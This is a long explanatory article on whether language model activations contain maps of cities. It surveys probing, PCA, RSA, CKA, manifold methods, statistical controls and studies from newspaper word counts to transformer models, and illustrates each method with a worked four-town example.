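# City Layouts in Language Model Activations: The Geometry of Place Representations

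## What it would mean for a model to contain a map

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train them on very large collections of writing. A model turns every place name into a long list of numbers, and researchers have asked whether these lists are arranged like the places themselves, with the numbers for Paris close to those for Brussels and far from those for Tokyo. If they are, the model might be said to contain a map.

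Interest in this question comes from a wider dispute over what training on text produces. Sceptics hold that a model accumulates vast numbers of statistical associations between words, which can imitate knowledge of the world without forming an organised picture of it. Their opponents hold that predicting text well favours a compact internal model of the things the text describes (a "world model"). They also hold that a system trained on strings of words can learn more than facts about strings, just as people who learn a language by ear learn more than facts about sound. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues this in the case of grammar. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial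 sense.

Geography suits the dispute because cities have exact, publicly known coordinates, unlike concepts such as honesty. It is also a fairly modest test. Mitchell describes a ladder, due to Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they can help answer. Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are a look-up table of memorised answers, a map, an orrery (a mechanical solar system with moving parts) and a simulator that captures causes. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. A map of cities inside a language model would therefore put the model one rung above memorised answers, without settling whether it reaches the higher rungs.

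A chatbot that gives correct distances between cities may have memorised them, so researchers look inside the model to find out whether it contains a map. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a similar example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but they point out that it seems unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game.

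Even there, the two camps are harder to separate than they sound. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, observes that places in one region tend to share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. A system that tracked only which words occur together would still represent neighbouring places with similar numbers.

### One place name inside a transformer

Almost all the models in question are transformers, which are neural networks built as a stack of similar layers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Paris" is usually a single token. The software then looks up a starting vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token in a table. At this point "Paris" has the same vector whether the text is about the French capital, the town in Texas or the Trojan prince.

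The vector then goes up through the layers, of which there are 32 in Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta that many of these studies use, and 96 in OpenAI's GPT-3. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, so that an earlier mention of Texas can alter the vector for "Paris". The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector: each computes an adjustment and adds it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as a sum, which in simplified notation is

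h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the vector for one token after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and what a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation is the residual stream's vector at one layer for one token. It has hundreds of entries in small models, 4,096 in Llama-2-7B, and can have tens of thousands in large models.

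Most studies of place names record the activation at the last token of the name. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Los" can't contain information from "Angeles", and only the last token of a name can draw on the whole name. The choice of token matters more than the example of Paris suggests. When Barenholtz ran the names of places and historical figures through Pythia, a family of models built for research, 97 percent of the names took more than one token, with a median of three. At the lowest layer, the last token's vector therefore usually represents only a fragment of the name, and later layers have to combine the fragments into a representation of the place.

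Repeating this for many names gives a cloud of points at each layer, one point per place. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) set out to extract a literal map of the world from such a cloud of 39,585 places.

Latitude need not be stored in any single one of the 4,096 numbers. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole residual stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation changes all the individual numbers but keeps the distances and angles between the points, so anyone looking for a map looks at how the points are arranged.

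### Flat shapes, bent shapes and the space around them

A set of points in a 4,096-dimensional space may lie on or near a manifold, which is a smooth, possibly bent, low-dimensional shape such as a curve or sheet.

The usual illustration of a manifold is a sheet of paper. The sheet has two dimensions because two numbers, the distances from its left and bottom edges, locate any spot on it. If someone crumples the sheet, two numbers still locate any spot, so it remains two-dimensional even though it now bends through three dimensions. (Strictly, a manifold bends without creasing.) The distance between two spots then depends on whether it is measured along the paper or through the air. Spots at opposite ends of the flat sheet may touch once it is crumpled, but the distance between them along the paper is unchanged.

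Activations also lie on a shape with far fewer dimensions than the space that contains it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the dimension of the activations in six models whose vectors have between 768 and 2,048 entries. The estimate varies by layer but peaks at about 19 to 22 in all six models, which is 1 to 3 percent of the number of entries.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) examine a simpler, one-dimensional case in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They took activations for the years of the twentieth century from GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, and isolated the part that concerns years. The points form a curve that runs from 1900 to 1999 in nearly perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. However, the curve weaves through the three dimensions in which they plotted it rather than running straight.

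They suggest that bending makes a shape more useful to the layers above, which start by taking weighted sums of the numbers they receive. If the years lay on a straight line, a weighted sum could recover the year but not, for example, how close it is to 1950. If they lay on a suitably bent curve, weighted sums could recover both. This argument gives a reason bending would be useful, but it doesn't demonstrate that training bends the curve for that reason.

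For places, one would expect a two-dimensional shape, with one dimension for latitude and one for longitude. Some bending would not be surprising, since the Earth's surface is two-dimensional but curves around in three dimensions and closes on itself.

### Cities on the Earth and streets in a city

Researchers have looked for maps at two scales. The larger scale covers the whole Earth or a large country, and the places are cities and sometimes lakes, islands or famous buildings. People write about these places often, and the distances between them can reach thousands of kilometres over a curved surface.

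At the smaller scale, the places are streets, intersections or landmarks within one city. The Earth's curvature can be ignored, there is far less text about any one place, and "near" may mean a short distance along the streets rather than in a straight line. Gurnee and Tegmark worked at both scales. Their lists include Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea as well as the Borden Avenue Bridge in New York.

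Some street-scale work trains a new model only on routes, without ordinary text. Both sides of the dispute have drawn evidence from one such project, on Manhattan. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* cites it as a case where a model gave good directions without a coherent map, using "bags of heuristics", or many disconnected rules of thumb. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked inside one of the project's models and found an accurate street map.

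### Four things "contains a map" can mean

Part of the disagreement is about words. A study that finds a map may have established any of four different properties.

The layout is readable if a trained decoder can recover it from the activations. Researchers typically use a linear probe, a simple regression that they fit on the activations and true coordinates of many cities and then test on cities left out of the fitting. The probe succeeds if, for example, it puts Lima, one of the left-out cities, on the Pacific coast of South America and does about as well with the others.

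A map is prominent if it occupies the directions along which the activations vary most. Principal component analysis finds these directions without using any coordinates. Suppose someone plots European cities along the top two. If Lisbon appears at one edge and Moscow at the other, with Paris and Warsaw in order between them, position is prominent. If the plot separates large cities from small towns instead, size is prominent, and the map may still be there in directions along which the activations vary less.

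A layout is distance-preserving if the distances between activations match the distances between the places, up to scale. Tokyo is about 37 times as far from Paris as Brussels is, so in a perfect case its activation would also be about 37 times as far from the activation for Paris. In practice, researchers look for a correlation between the two sets of distances.

Finally, the model uses the layout if its output depends on the layout. Researchers can test this with an intervention, which means changing an activation while the model runs. For example, they might shift the activation for Paris to Tokyo's position in the layout and check whether the model then gives the local time in Paris as if the city were in Japan.

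Some philosophers think an internal structure should be called a map only if the system uses it. Williams (2025) argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that resemblances between a system's internal states and the outside world are easy to find, because there are so many ways of pairing one with the other. On the account Williams examines, a resemblance counts as a representation only if the system uses it to succeed at some task. The best-known example is in rats, where certain cells in the hippocampus, a region of the brain, fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and cells for adjacent spots tend to fire together. Several theories of route planning propose that the brain uses this pattern to find a short way to a goal.

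### Why none of the four guarantees the next

A probe can read a layout that accounts for very little of the variation in a model's activations. On Llama-2-7B, the probe has 4,096 adjustable weights for each coordinate, and it need not favour the directions with the most variation. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to classify its inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard. The network got both right on all the test data, and its last step handled both in the same way. Yet in the layer just before that step, the easy property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. If a map of cities accounted for as little variance as the hard property, a probe could still read it and the model could still rely on it, but a plot of the directions with the most variation would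 barely show it.

A map can be prominent in the activations even if distances between activations don't match distances between cities. The squared distance between two activations is the sum of their squared differences along a full set of perpendicular directions. Position could occupy the two directions with the most variance and still contribute only 30 percent of that sum, with language, size and fame making up the rest. The map can also be stretched and still be a map, like the Mercator projection, which draws Greenland almost as large as Africa.

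If every straight-line distance between activations matched the corresponding distance in the layout up to scale, the cloud of activations would be a scaled copy of the layout, which would therefore be both readable and prominent. A moderate correlation between the distances is a much weaker finding and guarantees neither property.

Preserved distances also don't show that the model uses them. Li and colleagues point out that an activation might consist of two parts, with the world model in one and the rest of the network reading only the other. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave language models a long list of the words in the order of a random walk across it. After enough steps, the activations took on the layout of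 the grid, and distances between activations correlated with distances between squares. The researchers then showed the models examples of a simple rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to a new word. Openly released models reached only about 40 percent accuracy on a four-by-four grid. Some of them passed 75 percent when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the only difficulty.

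Lepori and colleagues call the layouts that their models picked up from a single prompt "largely inert". Their experiment shows that a model can represent a layout but make little use of it, though a map of world cities learned over the whole of training might behave differently. At the street scale, Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections almost perfectly from their model. They state that they have not shown the model using that layout, although they do show it using other spatial information.

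A model may also use a map that no one can read from its activations. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data while the data stay encrypted. A system built that way could depend on a map at every step without a linear probe detecting it. A language model is unlikely to work like this because such calculation is too slow for many practical purposes. Even so, a failed search for a readable map is weaker evidence than a successful one.

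## How the shape of a set of activations is measured

A study's conclusion about whether a map is readable, prominent or distance-preserving depends partly on the measure it uses. Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations.

Four towns sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Towns at opposite corners belong to the same country. An imaginary model gives each town an activation of three numbers: its two coordinates and a 0 or 10 to mark its country.

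| Town | Position on the map | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 10) |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 10) |
| D | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

On the map, A is 1 away from B and 1.41 away from D. In the activations, A and D are still 1.41 apart because they share a country, but A and B are in different countries and are √(1² + 10²) = 10.05 apart. The activations contain every town's exact position, but the town furthest from A on the map is the nearest to it in activation space.

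### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average activation from every activation and finds the direction along which the centred points spread out most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the rows of a matrix X are the n centred activations, these directions are the eigenvectors of XᵀX / n. Each direction's eigenvalue λ is the variance along it, and λ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues is its share of the total variance.

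For the four towns, the variances are 0.25 for each coordinate and 25 for country. Country is therefore the first principal component, with 25 / 25.5 = 98 percent of the variance, and a plot along it shows two dots, one per country. The map accounts for the other 2 percent. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* that this is the typical failure of PCA. PCA doesn't use the towns' coordinates, though, so any map in its plot must come from the activations.

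A plot of only two components can also make a shape look simpler than it is. Earlier researchers had found that the days of the week and the months form circles in the activations of Mistral 7B, an openly released model. When Modell and colleagues added a third component to the plots, they found that the circles also rose and fell along it.

### Probes and how to score them

Most studies fit their linear probes by ridge regression, which predicts each coordinate as a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. With the activations in the rows of A and the true coordinates in the rows of Y, the weights are

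W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ, which here has nothing to do with eigenvalues, sets the strength of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark chose it by leaving out one training place at a time and checking how well the rest predicted it.

For the four towns, a probe with no penalty gives a weight of 1 to the relevant coordinate and 0 to everything else, and recovers the map exactly. The usual score is

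R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

which here equals 1. With λ = 1 (and centred data), every predicted town moves halfway towards the middle of the square and R² falls to 0.75, although the predicted layout is still a perfect square. Rank correlation, which compares only the order of the true and predicted values, stays at 1. The two scores often differ in this way when a probe has the arrangement right but the scale wrong.

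Gurnee and Tegmark also report each place's proximity error, which is the fraction of places whose predictions land closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5, and lower is better. They use this measure because an error of 500 kilometres is much more serious on the crowded East Coast of the United States than in Siberia.

A probe's main weakness is that it has so many weights. Three weights and a constant can fit any four numbers, so the same probe would fit the towns' populations, or four random numbers, just as exactly. If it is fitted on only A, B and C, with a very light penalty, it puts D at about (0.005, 0.005), almost on top of A, the other town in D's country. Leaving out each town in turn gives an R² of about −3. The layout is in the activations, but three towns are too few to find the weights that extract it.

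Linear probing also reveals only the information researchers look for in the activations, as Park (2026) warns in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*.

### Comparing all the distances at once

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare activity across brain areas, people and species. For places, it correlates the distances between all pairs of activations with the distances between the same pairs on the ground. A probe can recover the map of the four towns perfectly, but the correlation is exactly −1, the lowest possible score, because every pair that is close on the map is far apart in the activations and vice versa.

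The number of pairs can make an RSA result look more certain than it is. A thousand cities give 499,500 pairs, but each city appears in 999 of them, so the pairs are not independent observations.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) takes a table of distances and places points, usually in two dimensions, so that the distances between them match the table as closely as possible. The classical version squares the distances, centres the table by rows and columns, and takes its leading eigenvectors. With straight-line distances it gives the same layout as PCA, so the four towns again fall into two pairs about 10 apart.

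Tiblias and colleagues turn this procedure around. In their supervised version, the researcher states what the distances d ought to be if the activations have a certain shape. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the activations x that produces them, by minimising

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

over all pairs. They score the result by its stress on held-out data, which is the sum of the squared differences between projected and expected distances, divided by the sum of the squared expected distances. A projection that keeps the first two numbers and drops the third reproduces the four-town map with a stress of 0. The method is close to a probe in spirit, and it too can only test shapes that someone has thought of. Tiblias and colleagues also found that rival shapes often get very similar scores, so they needed many repetitions to separate them.

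Procrustes alignment measures how well one cloud of points, X, fits onto another, Y, after X is shifted, rotated, reflected and resized. The misfit is the smallest possible value of ‖sXR − Y‖² / ‖Y‖², where s is the change of size, R is the rotation or reflection, and both clouds are centred. Unlike a probe, Procrustes alignment resizes every direction by the same factor. For the four towns (with a zero added to each map position so that both clouds have three dimensions), the best fit shrinks everything to about a fiftieth of its size and leaves a misfit of 98 percent. Removing the country number first would reduce the misfit to zero. A Procrustes score therefore means little unless the study also reports which directions it kept.

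### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare two networks, or two layers of one network. One can use the same formula to compare activations with a map. It works with inner products between points rather than distances, though the two are closely related: the squared distance between points i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, where K is the table of inner products. With both sets of points centred, linear CKA is

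CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or resizing either cloud doesn't change it, but stretching one direction more than another does.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity to stretching. They proved that any measure that ignores all such stretching is useless when the activations have at least as many independent dimensions as examples, because it gives every such set the same score. But the sensitivity also lowers the CKA of the four towns to only 2 / (100.01 × 1.41) = 0.014. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the same effect in image classifiers, where shifting groups of points lowers CKA even when a flat boundary separates the classes as well as before. The country number in the example is a shift of this kind. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two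 networks can compute the same function, and match exactly by a weaker standard of alignment, while their CKA tends to zero.

In the example, RSA gives −1 and CKA gives roughly zero, even though both compare tables of similarities. *Contravariance Theory* explains that RSA discards each point's similarity to itself and the average similarity between different points, while CKA keeps both. Here the self-similarities almost exactly cancel the negative contribution of the other pairs. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to a version of RSA that corrects for correlations among the distances. The plain versions of RSA and CKA can still disagree, as they do in this example.

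*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders many such measures by strictness. The distances between points determine the order of those distances, which determines how each point's neighbours rank by closeness, which determines its k nearest neighbours. Two sets of points can therefore have the same nearest neighbours but different distances. If a model stretched long distances more than short ones without changing their order, every point would keep the same neighbours, but CKA could be lower. The claim that a model preserves geography is therefore much stronger when it refers to distances than when it refers to neighbours.

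### Counting dimensions and measuring along a bend

One way to look for a map is to check whether the activations form a two-dimensional shape. Their dimension can be estimated from the PCA eigenvalues λ as (Σλ)² / Σλ², which equals 2 if two directions have equal variance and the others have none. The four towns score only 1.04, because country accounts for nearly all of the variance.

Another common estimate of dimension uses the distances between neighbouring points, and can work on bent shapes. For each point, one divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour, r₂, by the distance to its nearest, r₁. In a space with more dimensions, the volume around a point grows faster with distance, so the second neighbour tends to be only slightly further away than the first. The estimate is n / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁), where n is the number of points. It is 0.5 for the four activations and infinite for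 the four towns on the map, because each town's two nearest neighbours are equally far away. Neither value is close to 2, because the formula assumes many points scattered at random, and the four corners of a square don't meet that assumption.

The estimate is more reliable with thousands of cities, but it can't show by itself that the activations contain a map. A value of 2 could reflect size and fame as easily as latitude and longitude. A value near 20, like those the previous section reported for activations in general, is compatible with a two-dimensional map mixed with other information.

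Bending causes a different problem by making straight-line distances differ from distances along the shape, as on the crumpled sheet of paper. Modell and colleagues argue that the distance along the shape is often the meaningful one. They assume that each value of a feature, such as a year, corresponds continuously to one point on the shape. They also assume that, at short range, the cosine of the angle between two activations falls with the distance between their values in the same way everywhere. From these assumptions they prove that the length of any path on the shape equals a constant times the length of the corresponding path between values. Straight-line distances between far-apart points need not be proportional to the distances between their values.

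One way to estimate distances along a shape is to join each point to its K nearest neighbours, using the smallest K that connects all the points, and add up the lengths of the links along the shortest route. Measured this way, the distances between twentieth-century years in GPT-2 didn't match the calendar, since recent years were further apart than early ones. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation with distance along the curve to 0.99. This scale was chosen after the plain one had failed, so the result is less convincing than a prediction made in advance. A map of cities could plausibly have a similar distortion, with more room for the regions that people write about most.

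The method is vulnerable to short circuits, which are false links between two folds of a sheet. A single one can ruin a large number of estimated distances, and Modell and colleagues write that researchers often have to remove them by hand. The method also doesn't help with the four towns, because measuring along the shape corrects for bending but not for an unrelated feature that pushes points apart. If each town is linked only to its nearest neighbour, the graph splits into two unconnected parts, one for each country. With more neighbours, the shortest route from A to B is still 10.05.

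### Controls

The choice of held-out places matters when researchers test a probe. With a random split, the training set will almost certainly contain other cities from the same country as each test city. Gurnee and Tegmark explain that a probe could then get a high R² even if the model represented only which country a place belongs to, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could weight each direction by that country's latitude or longitude and so put every city at the centre of its country, but the geography would be in the probe rather than the model.

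The solution is to hold out whole countries or regions. In the example, a lightly penalised probe trained only on A and D puts both B and C in the middle of the square, which shows that it has learned nothing about where the other country's towns lie. But this test is hard, and a poor result doesn't prove that a model has no map. As with the single missing town, the training data may be too limited to separate position from country.

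Researchers can shuffle the labels, giving each place the coordinates of another at random, and repeat the whole analysis to see what score a method gives when the labels are unrelated to the activations. In a test with durations instead of places, Tiblias and colleagues measured fit by the negative logarithm of stress, so higher scores mean a better fit. Three models scored between 2.2 and 2.6 with the true labels and about 0.5 with random ones.

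For CKA, this control is essential because chance isn't zero. There are 24 ways to assign the four towns to the corners of the square. Eight of them give a CKA of 0.014 and sixteen give 0.71, for an average of 0.48. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a general correction. They shuffle one set of points K times (200 in their simulations) and compute

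p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) / (K + 1)

They then rescale the real score so that zero means "no better than a high-scoring shuffle". The guarantee holds only if the points are interchangeable. They note that clustered samples need restricted shuffles, and cities grouped into countries seem a clear case. In the example, swapping the two towns within each country doesn't change the RSA, CKA or Procrustes scores, so these scores don't measure how the towns are arranged within a country.

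Searching through layers also inflates the score. A study that tries all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B and reports the best has 32 chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by taking the best layer for every shuffle as well. When they compared language models with image models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between nearest-neighbour agreement and ability stayed at about 0.85. Shi and colleagues reply that correcting a maximum over layers can itself cause such a drop, and that the trend keeps its direction when they compare fixed layers. For maps of cities, the simplest precaution is to choose the layer on one set of places and report the score on another.

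Untrained networks are a useful baseline because even random weights pass on some information about the input. Beckmann and colleagues, for instance, could decode coordinates from their Manhattan model with an R² of about 0.5 before training and 0.988 afterwards.

Comparisons between models should use the same number of dimensions. With 1,000 cities, a probe without a penalty can usually fit any coordinates perfectly from activations of 4,096 numbers, but not from word vectors of 300. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA also grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples, assuming equal variance in every direction. Shi and colleagues find that the chance level depends on the effective dimension, which can be far smaller than the width when a few directions hold most of the variance. Researchers can reduce both models' representations to the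 same number of principal components, as Gurnee and Tegmark did for their probes, but this can remove the geographic layout, as it does for the four towns, where keeping one component preserves only the country.

### Maps spread across many features

The four-town model uses a separate number for country. Real models probably don't, because they seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and interfere with each other, which is known as superposition. A probe can correct for a small amount of overlap. If the country marker also added 10 to the first number, B would become (11, 0, 10) and C would become (10, 1, 10), and a probe could subtract the third number from the first to recover the coordinate. With thousands of overlapping features, the interference is harder to remove.

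Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating features, are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An activation x is encoded as z = ReLU(xW) and rebuilt as zD, where the rows of D are the dictionary's directions and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises using many directions at once. The method suits features that are either present or absent, such as "is in France", better than features that vary continuously, such as position.

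*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an autoencoder can represent a continuous shape. It may capture the shape, using the same small group of directions to rebuild every point. It may shatter the shape, using different directions for different stretches. Or it may dilute the shape across many directions that partly duplicate one another. In the paper's tests with artificial shapes, the outcome depended on how many directions the autoencoder could use at once. Too few led to shattering, and too many led to dilution.

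They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model, and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a shape took many more directions than the number of dimensions in the space containing it. In the case of calendar years, some learned features responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years. If the same happens to a map, one feature might respond to Iberia and another to the Baltic, and someone who inspected the features one at a time would see a list of regions rather than a map.

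Bhalla and colleagues could sometimes reconstruct a shape from separate features by looking at which features are active together and which exclude each other. This method recovered known shapes for temperature and colour, but they call it a workaround. Grouping features with similar directions worked badly, because features for adjacent parts of a shape need not have similar directions.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into as many as 32,000 regions instead of using a single dictionary of directions. It describes each activation by its region and its offset from the region's centre, much as an atlas gives a page and a position on the page. For the four towns, each country would be a region with one direction of variation, along the line from A to D in one and from B to C in the other. These lines are at right angles, so the two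 regions would need to be aligned to make a single map.

If the coordinates are known, one can look for the shape directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, generalises the linear probe for this purpose. An ordinary probe predicts latitude and longitude. The "Manifold Probe" searches for whatever functions of position the activations predict best, with a penalty on functions that vary too abruptly, and requires each new function to be uncorrelated with the previous ones. It then regresses the activations on these functions to find the direction that goes with each. Adding up the directions, each multiplied by its function, gives an estimate of the shape:

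φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

where z is a position, the f's are the functions and the u's are their directions. This works because information unrelated to position averages out, provided there are enough examples. Modell suggests that the largest models may need tens of thousands, or a preliminary PCA.

Modell applied the method to 17,381 places in the mainland United States, using half of them to fit activations from the middle of Llama-2-7B and half to test the result. Three functions were much easier to predict than the rest, and the best of them was easier to predict than latitude or longitude. Many of the top 32 functions picked out single states after a rotation that made them easier to interpret. Modell also showed that moving activations along a similar curve for release dates changed the years the model gave for songs, films and books, but didn't try this with places.

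The result for states could mean either that the activations contain a map bent enough for weighted sums to pick out small areas, or that they contain separate labels for the states. This method would include such labels in the shape because a state is a function of position. The four towns have the same ambiguity, because three functions of position fit their activations perfectly and one of those functions is the town's country.

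## Comparing distances between cities with distances between activations

Representational similarity analysis compares distances between activations with geographic distances between cities, and it doesn't require a trained probe. Researchers made this kind of comparison using word counts from newspapers well before they did so with transformers.

### Maps from newspapers

In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) hypothesized that "cities that are located together are debated together". They chose 50 large US cities and took three to five million words of mid-1990s articles from each of the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. In samples this small, Memphis and Nashville might never appear in the same paragraph, but both might appear near the same other words.

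Latent semantic analysis can pick up such indirect links. It counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph, gives less weight to words that are spread evenly over the paragraphs, and compresses the resulting table so that each word has a vector of 300 numbers. The compression step, singular value decomposition, is closely related to PCA. Louwerse and Zwaan took the cosine between each pair of city vectors and used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane. They compared this layout with the real map using a two-dimensional form of regression.

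The correlation with the real map was 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Twenty-eight students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a nearly blank sheet, scored 0.56. That comparison overstates how close the newspapers came to the students, whose correlations on the separate axes were 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude, compared with 0.61 and 0.32 for the Wall Street Journal.

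Louwerse and Zwaan noted that news stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville could get similar vectors just because "Tennessee" follows both. They therefore repeated the analysis on a trillion words of web text, counting only how often two city names occurred within four or five words of each other, and got a correlation of 0.32. The newspaper format therefore can't fully explain the result, but the simpler method needed about 250,000 times as much text to reach a score near the bottom of the newspapers' range. Multidimensional scaling also can't distinguish north from south, because flipping a map doesn't change its distances.

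Later work extended the idea to fiction and to human memory. *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language* (2012) reports that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle Earth, and *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that geographical maps don't strictly require any spatial computation. Word counts therefore already contain a rough map, so a language model's score means little without a comparison to simpler statistics.

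### Language models without extra geographic training

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, compared geographic distances with distances between activations for 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. They tested GPT-2 and two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers trained to fill in missing words. They used Word2Vec, a static word embedding, as a simpler baseline. They put each name into three short sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the activations from the last four layers.

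Liétard and colleagues asked whether the representations are isomorphic to the map, meaning that they have the same shape. They trained probes to predict coordinates rather than correlating two tables of distances. They scored each probe by how much smaller its average error in kilometres was than that of probes trained on shuffled coordinates, with 0 meaning no improvement and 1 meaning no error. With a linear probe on cities, the large BERT scored 0.56 and Word2Vec 0.50, while the other four models scored between 0.36 (GPT-2) and 0.47. With a small neural network as the probe, Word2Vec scored highest, at 0.67. Typical errors were still 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, which is small enough to identify the continent but not the country. They concluded that the representations were probably not isomorphic to the map, though the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa generally did better than the smaller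 ones.

They also computed the average cosine similarity between pairs of cities, which is closer to a comparison of distances.

| Model | Gap | Different countries | Same country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| BERT large | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| RoBERTa | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

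Word2Vec's much larger gap in average cosine doesn't by itself show that it separates countries far better than the transformers do. A transformer's activations tend to point in roughly the same direction, which pushes every cosine towards 1. Suppose all the Word2Vec vectors have length 1, and we add to each the same vector of length 3, at right angles to all of them. The straight-line distances between cities stay the same, but the average cosines rise from 0.51 and 0.24 to (9 + 0.51) / 10 = 0.951 and (9 + 0.24) / 10 = 0.924. The gap shrinks from 0.27 to 0.027, about the same as RoBERTa's. Subtracting the average activation before taking cosines would remove this effect.

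Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, did compare two tables of distances, but for 100 countries rather than for cities. Their models were DeBERTa-v2, a later relative of BERT, and GPT-Neo, an openly released model that predicts the next token. Both have between one and two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The prompt was "The latitude and longitude of X is", with a city's name in place of X, so it explicitly asked for location. For each country, they compared the order of the other countries by distance on the ground with the order by distance between activations, using Kendall's rank correlation:

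τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average τ was between 0.20 and 0.21, depending on how Chen and colleagues measured distance between activations. They don't state which of the two models these averages come from. A τ of 0.21 means that the activations match the map on about 60 percent of comparisons, such as whether Canada or Iran is nearer to the United States, where guessing would give 50 percent. This is a weak result, because τ depends only on the order of the distances, and a curved relation between the two distances would not lower it as long as one rose with the other. Chen and colleagues write that only 5 of 20 countries had a statistically significant τ, and they call the findings "not highly robust or conclusive", although their introduction describes a high correlation for cities in DeBERTa-v2. They rely more on their probes and on an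 experiment in which they edited the activations to see whether the models' answers changed.

### Regions that come out too near or too far

A single correlation for the whole world can hide large differences between regions. Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, counted, for each country's name, how many other countries' names had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it in BERT. The count was 1 for the United States, 6 for Canada, 12 for France and 30 for Uganda. The average was 5 for North American countries and 31 for South American ones.

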